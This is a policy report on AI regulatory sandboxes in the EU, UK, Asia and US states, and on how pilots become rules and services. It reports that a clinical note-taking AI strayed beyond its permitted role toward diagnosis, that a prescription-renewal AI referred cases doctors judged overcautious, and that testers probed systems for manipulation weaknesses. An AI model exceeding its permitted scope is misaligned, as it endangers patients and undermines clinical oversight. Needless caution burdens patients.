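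The lack of a presumption of conformity probably protects against leniency better than any of these measures. A company gains little from a flattering exit report if every later assessor can check its findings independently. The EU has in effect accepted that sandboxes will attract fewer companies in return for making forum shopping less rewarding. If it ever wants exit reports to count for more, it should agree on common test methods first.

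### What a non-binding text can do

Many sandboxes have nothing to do with the AI Act. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation for fields where EU law doesn't yet provide for sandboxes, according to Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). EU governments agreed on a text within three months.

The Brussels Times reports that, under the text, governments' rules should specify, among other things, who may enter, who is liable for damage and how a product reaches the market after the test. For cross-border sandboxes, the authorities should agree how to divide responsibilities and which legal arrangements apply. The text also calls for ways to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes.

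No government has to do any of this, because recommendations give guidance and have no legal consequences. The Brussels Times' *EU's science diplomacy merges research ambition with foreign policy goals* reports that the Council made this point about a different recommendation.

Even so, the text could help regulators who already want to work together. GFIN's participants regretted not agreeing in advance on staffing and confidentiality, which led to delays, and not discussing in more detail how to judge the tests. A standard list of things to settle beforehand would have prevented some of these problems.

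The Recommendation can't help where the obstacle is a lack of money or legal powers, and it can't make a reluctant regulator accept a foreign result. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This approach will work only where governments volunteer. But most governments moved slowly even under the AI Act's binding duty, so the lack of legal force may not be the Recommendation's biggest weakness.

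### Singapore starts with the testers

Singapore is trying to develop common testing practice before any law requires it. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, now an ongoing sandbox, companies and specialist testers use real products to work out what a sensible test looks like. If a government later wants to require testing, it can build on methods that people have already used.

This approach avoids GFIN's main difficulty, because a company needs a tester but not the approval of several regulators, each with its own admission rules. The programme had tested 30 applications by May 2026, while GFIN's two rounds produced two tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GFIN's regulators had to decide whether to let a firm operate in their markets and Singapore's testers didn't.

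The drawback is that nobody has to act on the results, so a regulator in another country can ignore a tester's report. The tester would have a better case for recognition if other testers reached the same verdict on the same system. To check this, two firms would have to test one system without seeing each other's results. National AI safety institutes have already tried joint tests of AI models.

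A sound test in one country may not count in another. The pilot's chatbot leaked only in Mandarin, so an accurate report based on the English test alone could still have misled a company that wanted to use the chatbot in Taiwan. A test report should therefore state which version, languages and kinds of user it covers. The second country can then test only what is missing.

### The case for doing things differently

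Companies lose time when sandboxes differ, but regulators can learn from the differences. Nobody yet knows the best way to run an AI sandbox. If all 27 member states use the same procedure and it has a flaw, regulators will have no better sandbox to compare theirs with.

Suppose one country admits 10 companies and supervises them closely, while another admits 60 and gives each a few meetings. If the 60 later break the rules no more often than the 10, close supervision may not be worth the effort. If they break them much more often, the second country should probably admit fewer. Neither country could learn this from its own sandbox. The comparison would still be uncertain, because the two groups of companies might differ from the start.

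Local conditions are another reason for sandboxes to vary. A country with many medical start-ups may need a different sandbox from a country whose applicants mostly sell hiring software. The EDPS suggests that some sandboxes should specialise in a technology rather than a sector. For example, banks and hospitals both use chatbots that invent facts, and regulators running a sandbox for only one sector may miss the common cause.

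Experiments also make planning harder for companies, which need to know what the rules will be when their product is ready. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that constant experimentation makes the AI Act a less stable regulatory environment. Small companies are likely to be affected most, since they can't easily pay lawyers to follow local practice in 27 member states.

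The best compromise is probably to standardise what authorities record and give them more freedom in how they run their sandboxes. Every authority could report how many cases it tested, what faults it found, how many staff hours it spent and whether the company later broke the rules. With that information, an assessor abroad could judge a single test and researchers could compare whole sandboxes. Much of this is up to the AI Board, which under the draft rules supplies the template for the authorities' annual reports and can revise its other templates in light of experience.

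## What carries a pilot into permanent rules and everyday services?

A successful trial can still change nothing, because an everyday service needs more than a good result. Someone has to take charge of the findings, a regulator or parliament has to change the rules, and a buyer has to pay. Staff, data systems and liability arrangements also have to fit the product. Different organisations usually make these decisions, and any of them can stop the process by refusing or delaying.

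Britain's sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, shows how long a pilot can take to change permanent rules. It has studied eleven products since 2024, and its findings went to a national commission whose advice the government accepted in October 2026. By early December, no change in binding law could be traced to the Airlock. It was never meant to test whether hospitals would buy the products.

### Where a successful trial can stop

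Imagine that a hospital tries an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. The drafts turn out to be more accurate than the ones busy doctors write. The tool could still fail to reach other hospitals for any of these reasons:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How the trial stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Take charge of the result | The regulator or health service | The team publishes a report and moves on, and nobody has the job of acting on it. |
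| Change the rule or guideline | The regulator, a minister or parliament | Every new maker has to ask the same legal question again. |
| Pay | The hospital or its funder | The tool is legal, but nobody buys it. |
| Prepare staff | Hospital managers | Doctors ignore the drafts or sign them unread. |
| Connect the data | The hospital's IT department | The tool can't read the records, or works worse on them than it did in the trial. |
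| Settle liability | Lawyers, insurers and courts | Doctors avoid the tool because they expect to take the blame for its mistakes. |

A second accuracy trial would help with few of these. It might persuade a buyer, but it wouldn't train anyone or settle who is liable.

Each step is probably easier when it builds on existing arrangements, just as US cities were more likely to adopt tested wording for letters they already sent. A hospital that stores tissue samples as digital images can add software to read them, while one that relies on microscopes has to buy scanners first.

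Even taking charge of the result is difficult, because engineers produce the evidence and lawyers have to use it. An engineer assessing "robustness" looks for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer thinks of a legal duty, and neither can easily check the other's work. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) propose that participants record how they turned each legal requirement into a test, what the test found and how they reported it, so that whoever revises the rules can compare results from many products. The researchers also want sandboxes to set their aims in advance, keep negative results and have a route for findings to reach guidance or law. Their plan ends with the revised rule and doesn't cover buyers or daily use.

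### Eleven products in the Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software with a medical purpose. Its rules date from 2002 and largely assume that a device stays the same after approval. The MHRA opened the Airlock in spring 2024 to learn where those rules don't fit AI.

Forty organisations applied to the MHRA's AI Airlock pilot, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The MHRA accepted five, and four finished in March 2025. The fifth, Lenus Health, which predicts risks for patients with chronic lung disease, withdrew (MHRA, *AI Airlock pilot cohort*). The second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, had 51 applications and included seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the products and the problems they raised.

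| Phase | Product | Use | Problem for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Philips AutoImpression | Radiology reports | Can artificial patient data count as evidence? |
| Pilot | AutoMedica SmartGuideline | Answers to medical questions | How should a maker control invented answers? |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Cancer care | How much explanation do doctors, patients and regulators need? |
| Pilot | Newton's Tree FAMOS | Monitoring of AI tools in hospitals | How can a hospital notice that a tool, or the way staff use it, has got worse? |
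| Phase 2 | TORTUS | Notes of consultations | When does a note-taking tool become a diagnostic device? |
| Phase 2 | Numan's Nu and Aegis | Weight-loss support | When does wellness advice become medical advice? |
| Phase 2 | NHS England Safe Summarisation | Discharge summaries | Which updates can go ahead without a new approval? |
| Phase 2 | Eye2Gene | Genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a tool that has few patients? |
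| Phase 2 | DeepX AI | Skin cancer triage | How can a maker find and correct worse results on some skin tones? |
| Phase 2 | Panakeia PANProfiler | Bowel cancer tissue | When is an improved version still the same device? |
| Phase 2 | Octopath | Cancer tissue | How should regulators judge a tool that finds more than experts do? |

AutoMedica's tool looks up official clinical guidelines before it answers. It made nothing up when answering 436 medical questions, while a model without this safeguard made something up 23 times. The safeguard clearly helped, but the tool's true error rate could still be about 1 in 145. The MHRA warns that such errors may be rare before a product goes on sale, and wants makers to keep looking for them afterwards.

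Some of the most useful findings came from watching people use AI. Newton's Tree monitored 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one of them relied too heavily on an AI tool. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience contributed.

TORTUS listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Without active safeguards, about 39% of its notes in real-world testing showed signs of going beyond that role, for example towards diagnosis. With safeguards on, the figure fell to 20%. One safeguard, meant to stop users from manipulating the system, worked well in a virtual test but made no significant difference in the real-world test, because the users weren't trying to manipulate it.

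Panakeia compared two versions of its software. The new one performed better and had the same purpose and level of risk. The existing rules could in principle allow such an update without a new assessment, but the guidance isn't clear. This might lead cautious makers to delay safe improvements and careless ones to release risky changes without review.

Octopath's software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a molecular stain supported many of the extra detections. An evaluation that treats the pathologists' count as correct would score those detections as errors even when the software is right.

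This evidence is thinner than the list of products suggests. Four of the seven products in the second phase took part only through workshops. The other three also went through virtual and "real-world" testing, but this used past or artificial data, or kept the software separate from decisions about patients. Companies wrote their own case studies, so the faults they reported are fairly believable, but someone else needs to check their good results. Technical experts also thought 6 to 12 months would have suited the tests better than the five or so available.

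### How much has changed in guidance and law?

The second phase ended with 31 recommendations. Thirteen are for the MHRA, ten for manufacturers, seven for *approved bodies* (the independent organisations that assess many devices before sale) and one for everybody. None is specifically for hospitals or whoever would pay for the products.

The clearest legal proposal is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker lists the changes it expects to make to a device, the tests each must pass and how it would undo a failed one. An approved body reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a full new assessment each time. In the Airlock, NHS England drew up such a plan for its summarisation tool, covering new prompts, reference data and underlying AI models. The plan would block any update that missed its limits for invented content or completeness.

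The MHRA's draft regulations, published on 8 May 2026, include such plans, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that a plan would set out possible future changes to medical software. Only devices that an approved body oversees would qualify. PANProfiler belongs to a class of laboratory tests that the draft doesn't cover, so the company behind it wouldn't benefit.

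It is hard to say how much the Airlock influenced the draft. The MHRA had already issued principles for such plans, and US regulators already use them, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes. The Airlock may have shown how the plans would work for particular products without being the reason the MHRA proposed them.

The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that the findings also went to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, issued 44 recommendations a year later. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all of them on 6 October 2026. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026. It is due to consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify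 it, and legislation would follow.

These are commitments, and the government's response made no immediate change to the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026).

One piece of finished guidance covers tools like TORTUS. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA doesn't regulate a tool as a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It's unclear how much the Airlock influenced this guidance. The guidance clarifies for makers which tools are exempt, but it leaves hospitals to judge whether those tools are safe, and TORTUS's results show that a note-taking tool can go beyond its stated purpose.

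An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found that participants were very satisfied with the second phase. They most consistently asked for clearer guidance across the whole system. The evaluation covered how the programme ran and what people thought of it, but did not measure effects on patients' health.

The Airlock has a big advantage in turning findings into rules because the same agency, the MHRA, runs the sandbox, writes guidance on devices and prepares changes to the regulations. The MHRA announced that the programme has also secured £1.2 million a year for 2026 to 2029, so it doesn't depend on yearly budgets. A third phase is open for applications. In June 2026 the MHRA (2026) also announced a sandbox for AI that predicts the safety of medicines, with up to five approaches in its first phase.

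### What a hospital still has to decide

Approval allows a hospital to use a product, but the hospital also wants to know whether the product is worth the money. Panakeia proposed measuring the share of cases in which its software gives a definite result and could replace a further laboratory test. If that happened in 600 of 1,000 cases, a manager could compare the price of the software with the cost of 600 tests. The standard evaluation of such devices doesn't include this measure, so a maker could pass every regulatory test and still be unable to tell a hospital whether the product is worth buying.

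Staff also need time to check what the software produces. TORTUS's output was correct 98.9% of the time by the company's measure, which leaves about 11 errors in every 1,000 items. Experts at the MHRA's workshops expected users to read less carefully as they came to trust a product. A hospital that buys a tool to save doctors' time may therefore lose the checking that made the tool safe. To detect this, the hospital could track how long doctors spend on each draft and how much they change, but it would need people to do the tracking and act on the results.

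Data can be just as difficult. Software that reads tissue slides may perform differently if a laboratory uses another scanner or stains its samples more heavily. A shared set of test images from many hospitals would help buyers compare products, but the Airlock did not settle who would own and update it.

Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the commission's call for evidence said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so they may have been unusually concerned. The commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the maker and the hospital must each provide. This could stop the burden from falling on frontline staff by default, although a contract doesn't settle what a court would expect of a doctor who followed the software's advice.

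In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Jennifer Dixon said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) had the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely. Dixon heads the Health Foundation, a health charity that did research for the commission.

### Can London's hospitals close the gap?

In June 2026 the MHRA announced London Region I, a sandbox that involves hospitals from the start. It will let up to ten manufacturers use AI devices in live care, according to the MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*. The MHRA's partners are the NHS in London and three local networks that help new technologies spread. The MHRA (2026) invited expressions of interest on 30 July, and the scheme runs until December 2028, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK regulator launches AI medical device sandbox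 to accelerate NHS adoption*.

This is a much more demanding test than the Airlock because the devices in London can affect a patient's treatment, which Airlock products could not. According to the MHRA's form for manufacturers, the devices must also be new to the UK market, at least for the purpose on trial, and each needs special permission from the MHRA before a hospital can use it.

The form for hospitals and other NHS providers covers several of the decisions that the Airlock left out. A provider must assess the risks to patients' data, supply the staff and other resources needed to use the device, and support the evaluation. It must also describe its leaders' capacity and how it governs AI, and it should have a plan to adopt the device more widely. These conditions make it less likely that a device will do well in a trial and then fail because the provider hadn't prepared for it.

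Money is the weakest part of the design. The MHRA asks providers to consider devices and plan for wider use, but the form doesn't commit anyone to buying a device that succeeds. A hospital could meet every condition, report good results and still stop using the device when the extra support ends. The plan would be more credible if it included an agreed price and a list of results that would trigger a purchase. A guaranteed purchase would go too far, since the hospital might find that the device works but isn't worth the cost.

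All the providers are in Greater London and volunteered, so they are probably better prepared than the average hospital. As with China's trials in favourable places, good results in London would be weaker evidence of what to expect at a small hospital with an old computer system.

The scheme has no results yet. A good test of its success would be how many hospitals, including those that never took part, use and pay for the devices a year after it ends.

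### Growth in Hong Kong, guidance in Norway

Hong Kong's banking regulator opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024. In March 2026, it and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions launched a larger version that also covers asset managers and electronic wallet operators. CoinGeek reports that participants get supervisory advice, technical support and free computing power.

The programme has clearly expanded, since it now takes in more sectors, but this is weaker evidence of success. The securities regulator pointed to the strong response from industry, which shows that firms wanted places, but not that the tested systems treated customers better or that any regulator changed a rule.

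The path from test to everyday use may also be shorter in finance than in health care. A bank that tests a fraud detector on its own systems can itself buy the product, employ the staff and own the data. In health care, a small company often makes the product, a hospital uses it and public money pays for it.

Hong Kong's sandbox also explores using AI to check the output of other AI systems. The Airlock had already looked at a version of this when Philips used one language model to judge radiology reports written by another. The MHRA warned that the models could reinforce each other's errors. Hong Kong's regulators could use that warning for free, but they are not required to read it.

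Norway's data protection sandbox is valuable mainly for the guidance it publishes. Finterai wanted banks to train a shared model without pooling customers' data, and needed to know how privacy law applied. Once the data protection authority publishes its reasoning, banks that never entered the sandbox can use it too. The authority can do this without new legislation because it is explaining existing law.

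| Scheme | What has happened so far | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | More products and three years of funding, with legal changes still in draft | Expansion |
| London Region I | A call for up to ten manufacturers | A new pilot, too early to classify |
| Hong Kong | Growth from banking to several financial sectors | Expansion |
| Norway | Findings from individual projects published as guidance | Permanent adoption of findings |

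Norway's sandbox can therefore have a lasting effect even if it doesn't grow, while Hong Kong's could keep expanding and never change any rules. Guidance is a modest kind of permanent adoption, though, because it only removes a legal doubt. A bank still has to pay for the system and persuade other banks to join before the idea becomes a service.

### What happens when the test ends?

Vietnam clearly separates testing from approval. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, and a decree with detailed sandbox rules followed on 1 May. A ministry or provincial government can issue a certificate that sets the area, length and size of a test, the safety conditions and any legal exemptions. Viet Nam News reports that the certificate gives no right to use the system outside those limits or after the test. Participants can get some protection from liability only if they keep to the approved conditions.

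There are good safety reasons to require a fresh decision after a test. A test may have lower legal requirements because it is small and supervised. If permission continued automatically, a firm could use an exemption meant for 200 users in a market of millions. The system may also have changed during the test, and a short trial can easily miss rare errors.

The EU draws the same line for its AI sandboxes, where an exit report can only help with a later assessment.

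But if nobody has planned for a fresh decision, a firm can be left without permission to sell its product. A device might help patients in a London hospital for two years, then lose its special permission while the maker waits for ordinary approval. The hospital would have to stop using it, and the maker would have no UK sales from it. Small firms are the least able to survive such a gap, and 76% of applicants to the Airlock's second phase were micro or small businesses. Some may not enter a sandbox at all if they see no route from it to ordinary approval.

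Regulators may also be tempted to keep extending the temporary permission, as Canada's securities regulators in effect did with cryptocurrency platforms.

A better arrangement would still require a new decision on full approval, but the regulator and the firm could agree before the test starts what evidence that decision will require. The regulator could also set itself a deadline. If no serious fault has appeared, existing users could keep the product under supervision until the decision, but the firm could not add new users and the extension would have a fixed end date. A firm that fails would then find out before paying for another year of work.

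The British commission has proposed a similar scheme, *staged authorisation*, in which a new AI model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller permission as evidence built up. Evidence from each stage would count towards the next. The government has committed the MHRA to exploring the idea, according to Gowling WLG. The main danger is that refusing permission becomes harder at each stage, because more patients and staff have come to depend on the product. The regulator would therefore need to set the conditions for stopping in advance.

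A health bill now before Parliament could shorten the route further. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that the bill would allow for a system in which the MHRA licenses devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. The MHRA could probably decide sooner on a device it had already observed in a sandbox. But its own staff would have helped to improve that device, so it would need to give the licensing decision to people who had no part in the test.

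## Are US states copying each other's AI sandboxes, and with what results?

In 2024, Utah set up the first AI sandbox run by a US state, and Texas and Delaware passed their own measures in 2025. Neither can have based its measure on Utah's results, because no company there had yet completed a twelve-month trial. Utah has since published early figures on an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors mostly agreed with the system, but there is no good evidence yet on whether patients are better off.

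### How Utah relaxes a rule for one company

Utah's 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's commerce department. It has four staff, according to a document on the website of the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. The office runs a research programme called the learning laboratory and chooses which uses of AI to study. It can also sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, which temporarily relaxes particular state rules for one company. The agency that enforces those rules must also sign.

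The current text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires a company to show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it has a plan to monitor the risks. The agreement may give the company extra time to fix a breach, reduce its fines or let it do something the law would otherwise block. All rules that the agreement doesn't mention stay in force, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

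According to its *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can bring what it learns into policy by publishing guidance, changing the terms of later agreements, or recommending legislation in the report it must give a legislative committee every November.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the scheme in May 2026. An agreement can still initially last at most 12 months, but the office can now extend it twice instead of once, for a total of up to three years. The office must also audit participants regularly. The amendments removed the requirement that the office set benchmarks with participants for each trial and assess outcomes. This may change little in practice, because the office must still report outcomes to legislators.

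Utah's supreme court had already opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. The sandbox accepted 31 firms within a year, many more than most state financial sandboxes had at the time. Nabil (2025), in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, attributes the difference to the legal sandbox's clearer entry rules, broader access and steady contact with the regulator.

### A chatbot law five months into the trial

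Utah signed its first AI agreement, with ElizaChat, on 2 December 2024. The company was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers who wanted to talk about relationships, emotions or personal goals (TechBuzz News, 2024).

ElizaChat risked breaking Utah law if a supportive conversation turned into therapy, which requires a licence there. According to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*, the agreement gave the company 30 days to correct any such lapse. In return, ElizaChat needed a safety protocol for passing severe cases to a trusted adult. The relief was modest because it did not include general permission to offer therapy.

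In 2025 Utah passed HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots. It requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI, limits how suppliers can sell or share users' data, and makes suppliers label any advertisement in a conversation (Utah Legislature, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the ElizaChat agreement and the office's talks with interested groups helped shape the law.

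HB 452 took effect in May 2025, only five months after ElizaChat signed its agreement, so legislators acted before a year-long trial could show whether the app helped or harmed students. They probably learned more from the drafting of the agreement, which forced officials to consider what separates support from therapy. They also had other evidence of a problem, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has told legislators that about 5% of the state's therapists report harm to clients from AI.

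The law is a case of permanent adoption, but it doesn't show that the app worked. There seem to be no public figures on how many students used it or how they fared.

Nevada took the opposite approach that year and banned AI systems from providing mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. The Kansas document summarises both laws side by side, so officials there could compare the wording, but neither summary includes results.

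### Renewing prescriptions with AI

Doctronic, a company that offers AI health advice and video visits with doctors, asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions. The two sides signed in October 2025, and the service started around the turn of the year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

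1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription data service, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreed list has 191 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and vitamins.

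Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed system authorise these renewals, or against the doctors named on them. Patients can still sue, and privacy, cybersecurity and federal law still apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

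The agreement sets up a staged deployment. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks them afterwards. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10%. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, including how often doctors agree with the AI. The agreement lists what to measure at each stage but sets no pass mark.

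In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). This was odd because Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board. The state refused to suspend the pilot a day later, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

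### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports as percentages. Out of every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewal in 72 cases | The first doctor agreed in 65 or 66 and wanted more information in the rest. In about 2, neither the first nor the second doctor found the renewal appropriate. |
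| Passed 28 cases to a doctor | The doctor agreed with this in about 19 and found it too cautious in about 9. |

The two cases that neither doctor approved matter most for safety, because a wrong renewal could do real harm, while the nine overcautious referrals took up some of patients' time.

The sample was small and was reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. A doctor who sees only what the AI collected may also miss anything the AI did not ask about.

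After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor had approved every prescription renewal, so this result reflects the AI and the doctors together. Even if the AI alone handled 250 renewals without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 80. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks its safeguards protect typical users.

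The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. It had only anecdotes, for example that patients liked being able to use the service at night or in another language.

Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still checking every renewal in advance, possibly because demand was low or the state was more cautious than the agreement required. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would take far longer than checking 250 patients. The first twelve-month term began at signing, so it ended in October 2026. It is unclear whether the state extended it.

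### What Utah changed for the next pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health care pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Officials said the August AI pilot uses lessons from Doctronic's, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

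The new terms address several weaknesses in the Doctronic agreement:

| Doctronic | New pilots |
|---|---|
| The company's own doctors judge the AI. | Outside evaluators will vet August AI. |
| The AI relies on the patient's answers and prescription data. | August AI will have better links to electronic health records. |
| The drug list has no risk levels. | August AI will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148. |
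| Critics found the company's liability unclear. | August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms. |
| The agreement sets no pass mark. | Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors and miss no case that calls for a doctor. |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by one of the critics, Michelle Mello of Stanford. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after it has been accepted, without the same scrutiny. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* is the source for the details of August AI's drug list and liability terms.

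Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives Nolla's pass mark. Doctronic would miss that mark if only its first reviewers counted (91% agreement), but would pass if approval by either of two doctors were enough (97%). Acne treatment is a different task from Doctronic's, so the same mark might not suit both. But a state that uses such a threshold needs to say in advance whose opinion counts.

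Utah has therefore learned from its own pilot, at least in how it designs agreements. It doesn't seem to have changed its prescribing law, since August AI still needed relief from state rules. The state also signed framework agreements with its two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, whose departments can now propose pilots. These pilots could be closer to everyday care than a separate app is, although the state must still approve each one.

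### What did the other states copy?

Several states now have programs called AI sandboxes, but they differ a lot. The table includes Ohio's because it opened later, in March 2026, and serves the state's own agencies.

| | Utah | Texas | Delaware | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Policy Act, 2024 | Responsible AI Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026 | House Joint Resolution 7 of 2025, which asks for a sandbox design | AI governance framework, 2024 |
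| Length of relief | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions | Up to 36 months | Left to the design stage | None, as agencies test tools under existing rules |
| Rules that stay in force | Federal law and anything the agreement doesn't relax | Federal law and the act's own bans, such as the ban on AI meant to encourage self-harm | Left to the design stage | State privacy requirements |
| Reporting | Monthly for Doctronic; the office reports yearly to legislators | Quarterly for participants; yearly report to legislators | Left to the design stage | No public schedule known |
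| Participants | At least seven companies | None known | None known | More than a dozen agencies |
| Published evaluation | Early figures for Doctronic | None known | None known | None known |

One of the seven Utah companies is Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Another is Legion, which Bruce (2026) lists among the health care pilots in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Delaware may have moved beyond the planning stage, since the law firm Hooper Lundy counts it among the states with active sandboxes.

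Texas seems to have borrowed Utah's general idea of temporary relief under supervision, but not its detailed terms. Utah negotiates almost everything with each company and decides every year whether to continue. Texas allows a single long test and lists some prohibitions that nobody can waive. Texas also put a different kind of agency in charge, its information technology department, with advice from a seven-member AI council.

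States probably adopted sandboxes partly to attract firms. Doctronic's founders say they chose Utah partly because it was friendly to technology and had the "most mature AI sandbox". They have also talked with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. A company can spread a sandbox model by asking each new state for the terms it got in the last one.

Utah's 2026 change may also be a sign of competition. In the first legislative session after the Texas law took effect, Utah raised the maximum length of an agreement from two years to three, the same as in Texas. But Utah also had a practical reason, because Doctronic had used up about two months of its first term before its service opened.

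Utah's commerce commissioner, Margaret Busse, hopes other states will recognise its validations of AI products. For now, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* points out, relief in Utah doesn't protect a company from liability under California or federal law. Another state could still use Utah's evidence without accepting its waiver, and the outside evaluations should make that easier.

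### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal rules that stand in the way of an AI product. Two months earlier, the federal government's AI Action Plan had recommended sandboxes run by federal agencies.

One argument for uniform relief is that a state such as Utah can't waive federal law, so a company with the state's consent may still be breaking a federal rule. A single federal office could deal with several agencies at once and give companies in every state the same terms. Doctronic's founders have considered a national route because going state by state is slow. But the bill concerns federal rules, so a company that wants its AI to renew prescriptions would still need to satisfy each state's licensing law.

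Nabil supports AI sandboxes but objects to the one in this bill. Nabil reads the bill as allowing waivers of almost any rule for up to twelve years, which would give the chosen firms a long advantage over competitors. Nabil would prefer waivers that last one or two years and cover only rules that actually block the test. The bill also sets no clear criteria for choosing firms.

The other main objection is to central control. The White House office isn't a regulator and lacks the expertise of agencies such as the FDA, yet its director could overrule them on appeal. Nabil wants separate sandboxes for each sector, run by the agencies that write the rules, so that they can use what they learn. The bill relies instead on annual reports to Congress and congressional votes, which Nabil considers too slow.

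A White House scheme also may not outlast the president who runs it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its sandbox under President Biden, then announced in early 2025, under President Trump, that it would take applications again. A company that relies on a twelve-year waiver could lose it after the next election.

Supporters can fairly reply that some products take more than a year or two to develop and that investors dislike short-term permissions. Utah partly addresses this concern by letting a company get three years, during which the state must review the trial twice.

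There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill. In October 2026, Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore was still describing a federal version of Utah's model as something the state was interested in and had discussed with people in Washington.

### States often don't know how their own trials went

Most state AI trials test tools for the state's own staff rather than relax rules for companies. Around 90% of state technology offices have started such trials, according to *States Should Move AI Pilot Programs from Siloed Tests to Statewide Deployment* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF warns that many states struggle to track outcomes or to expand trials beyond a single agency.

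ITIF recommends five states as models but reports few results from them. It credits Connecticut with 20 pilots, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a system that answers citizens' questions. It praises North Carolina for testing tools in 60-day cycles. For all five states, it omits how much time a tool saved, how many mistakes it made and whether staff kept using it.

This makes it hard for one state to learn from another. If five states try the same AI tool and only the two that keep it issue press releases, a sixth state will see no failures, just as journal readers see mostly successful trials.

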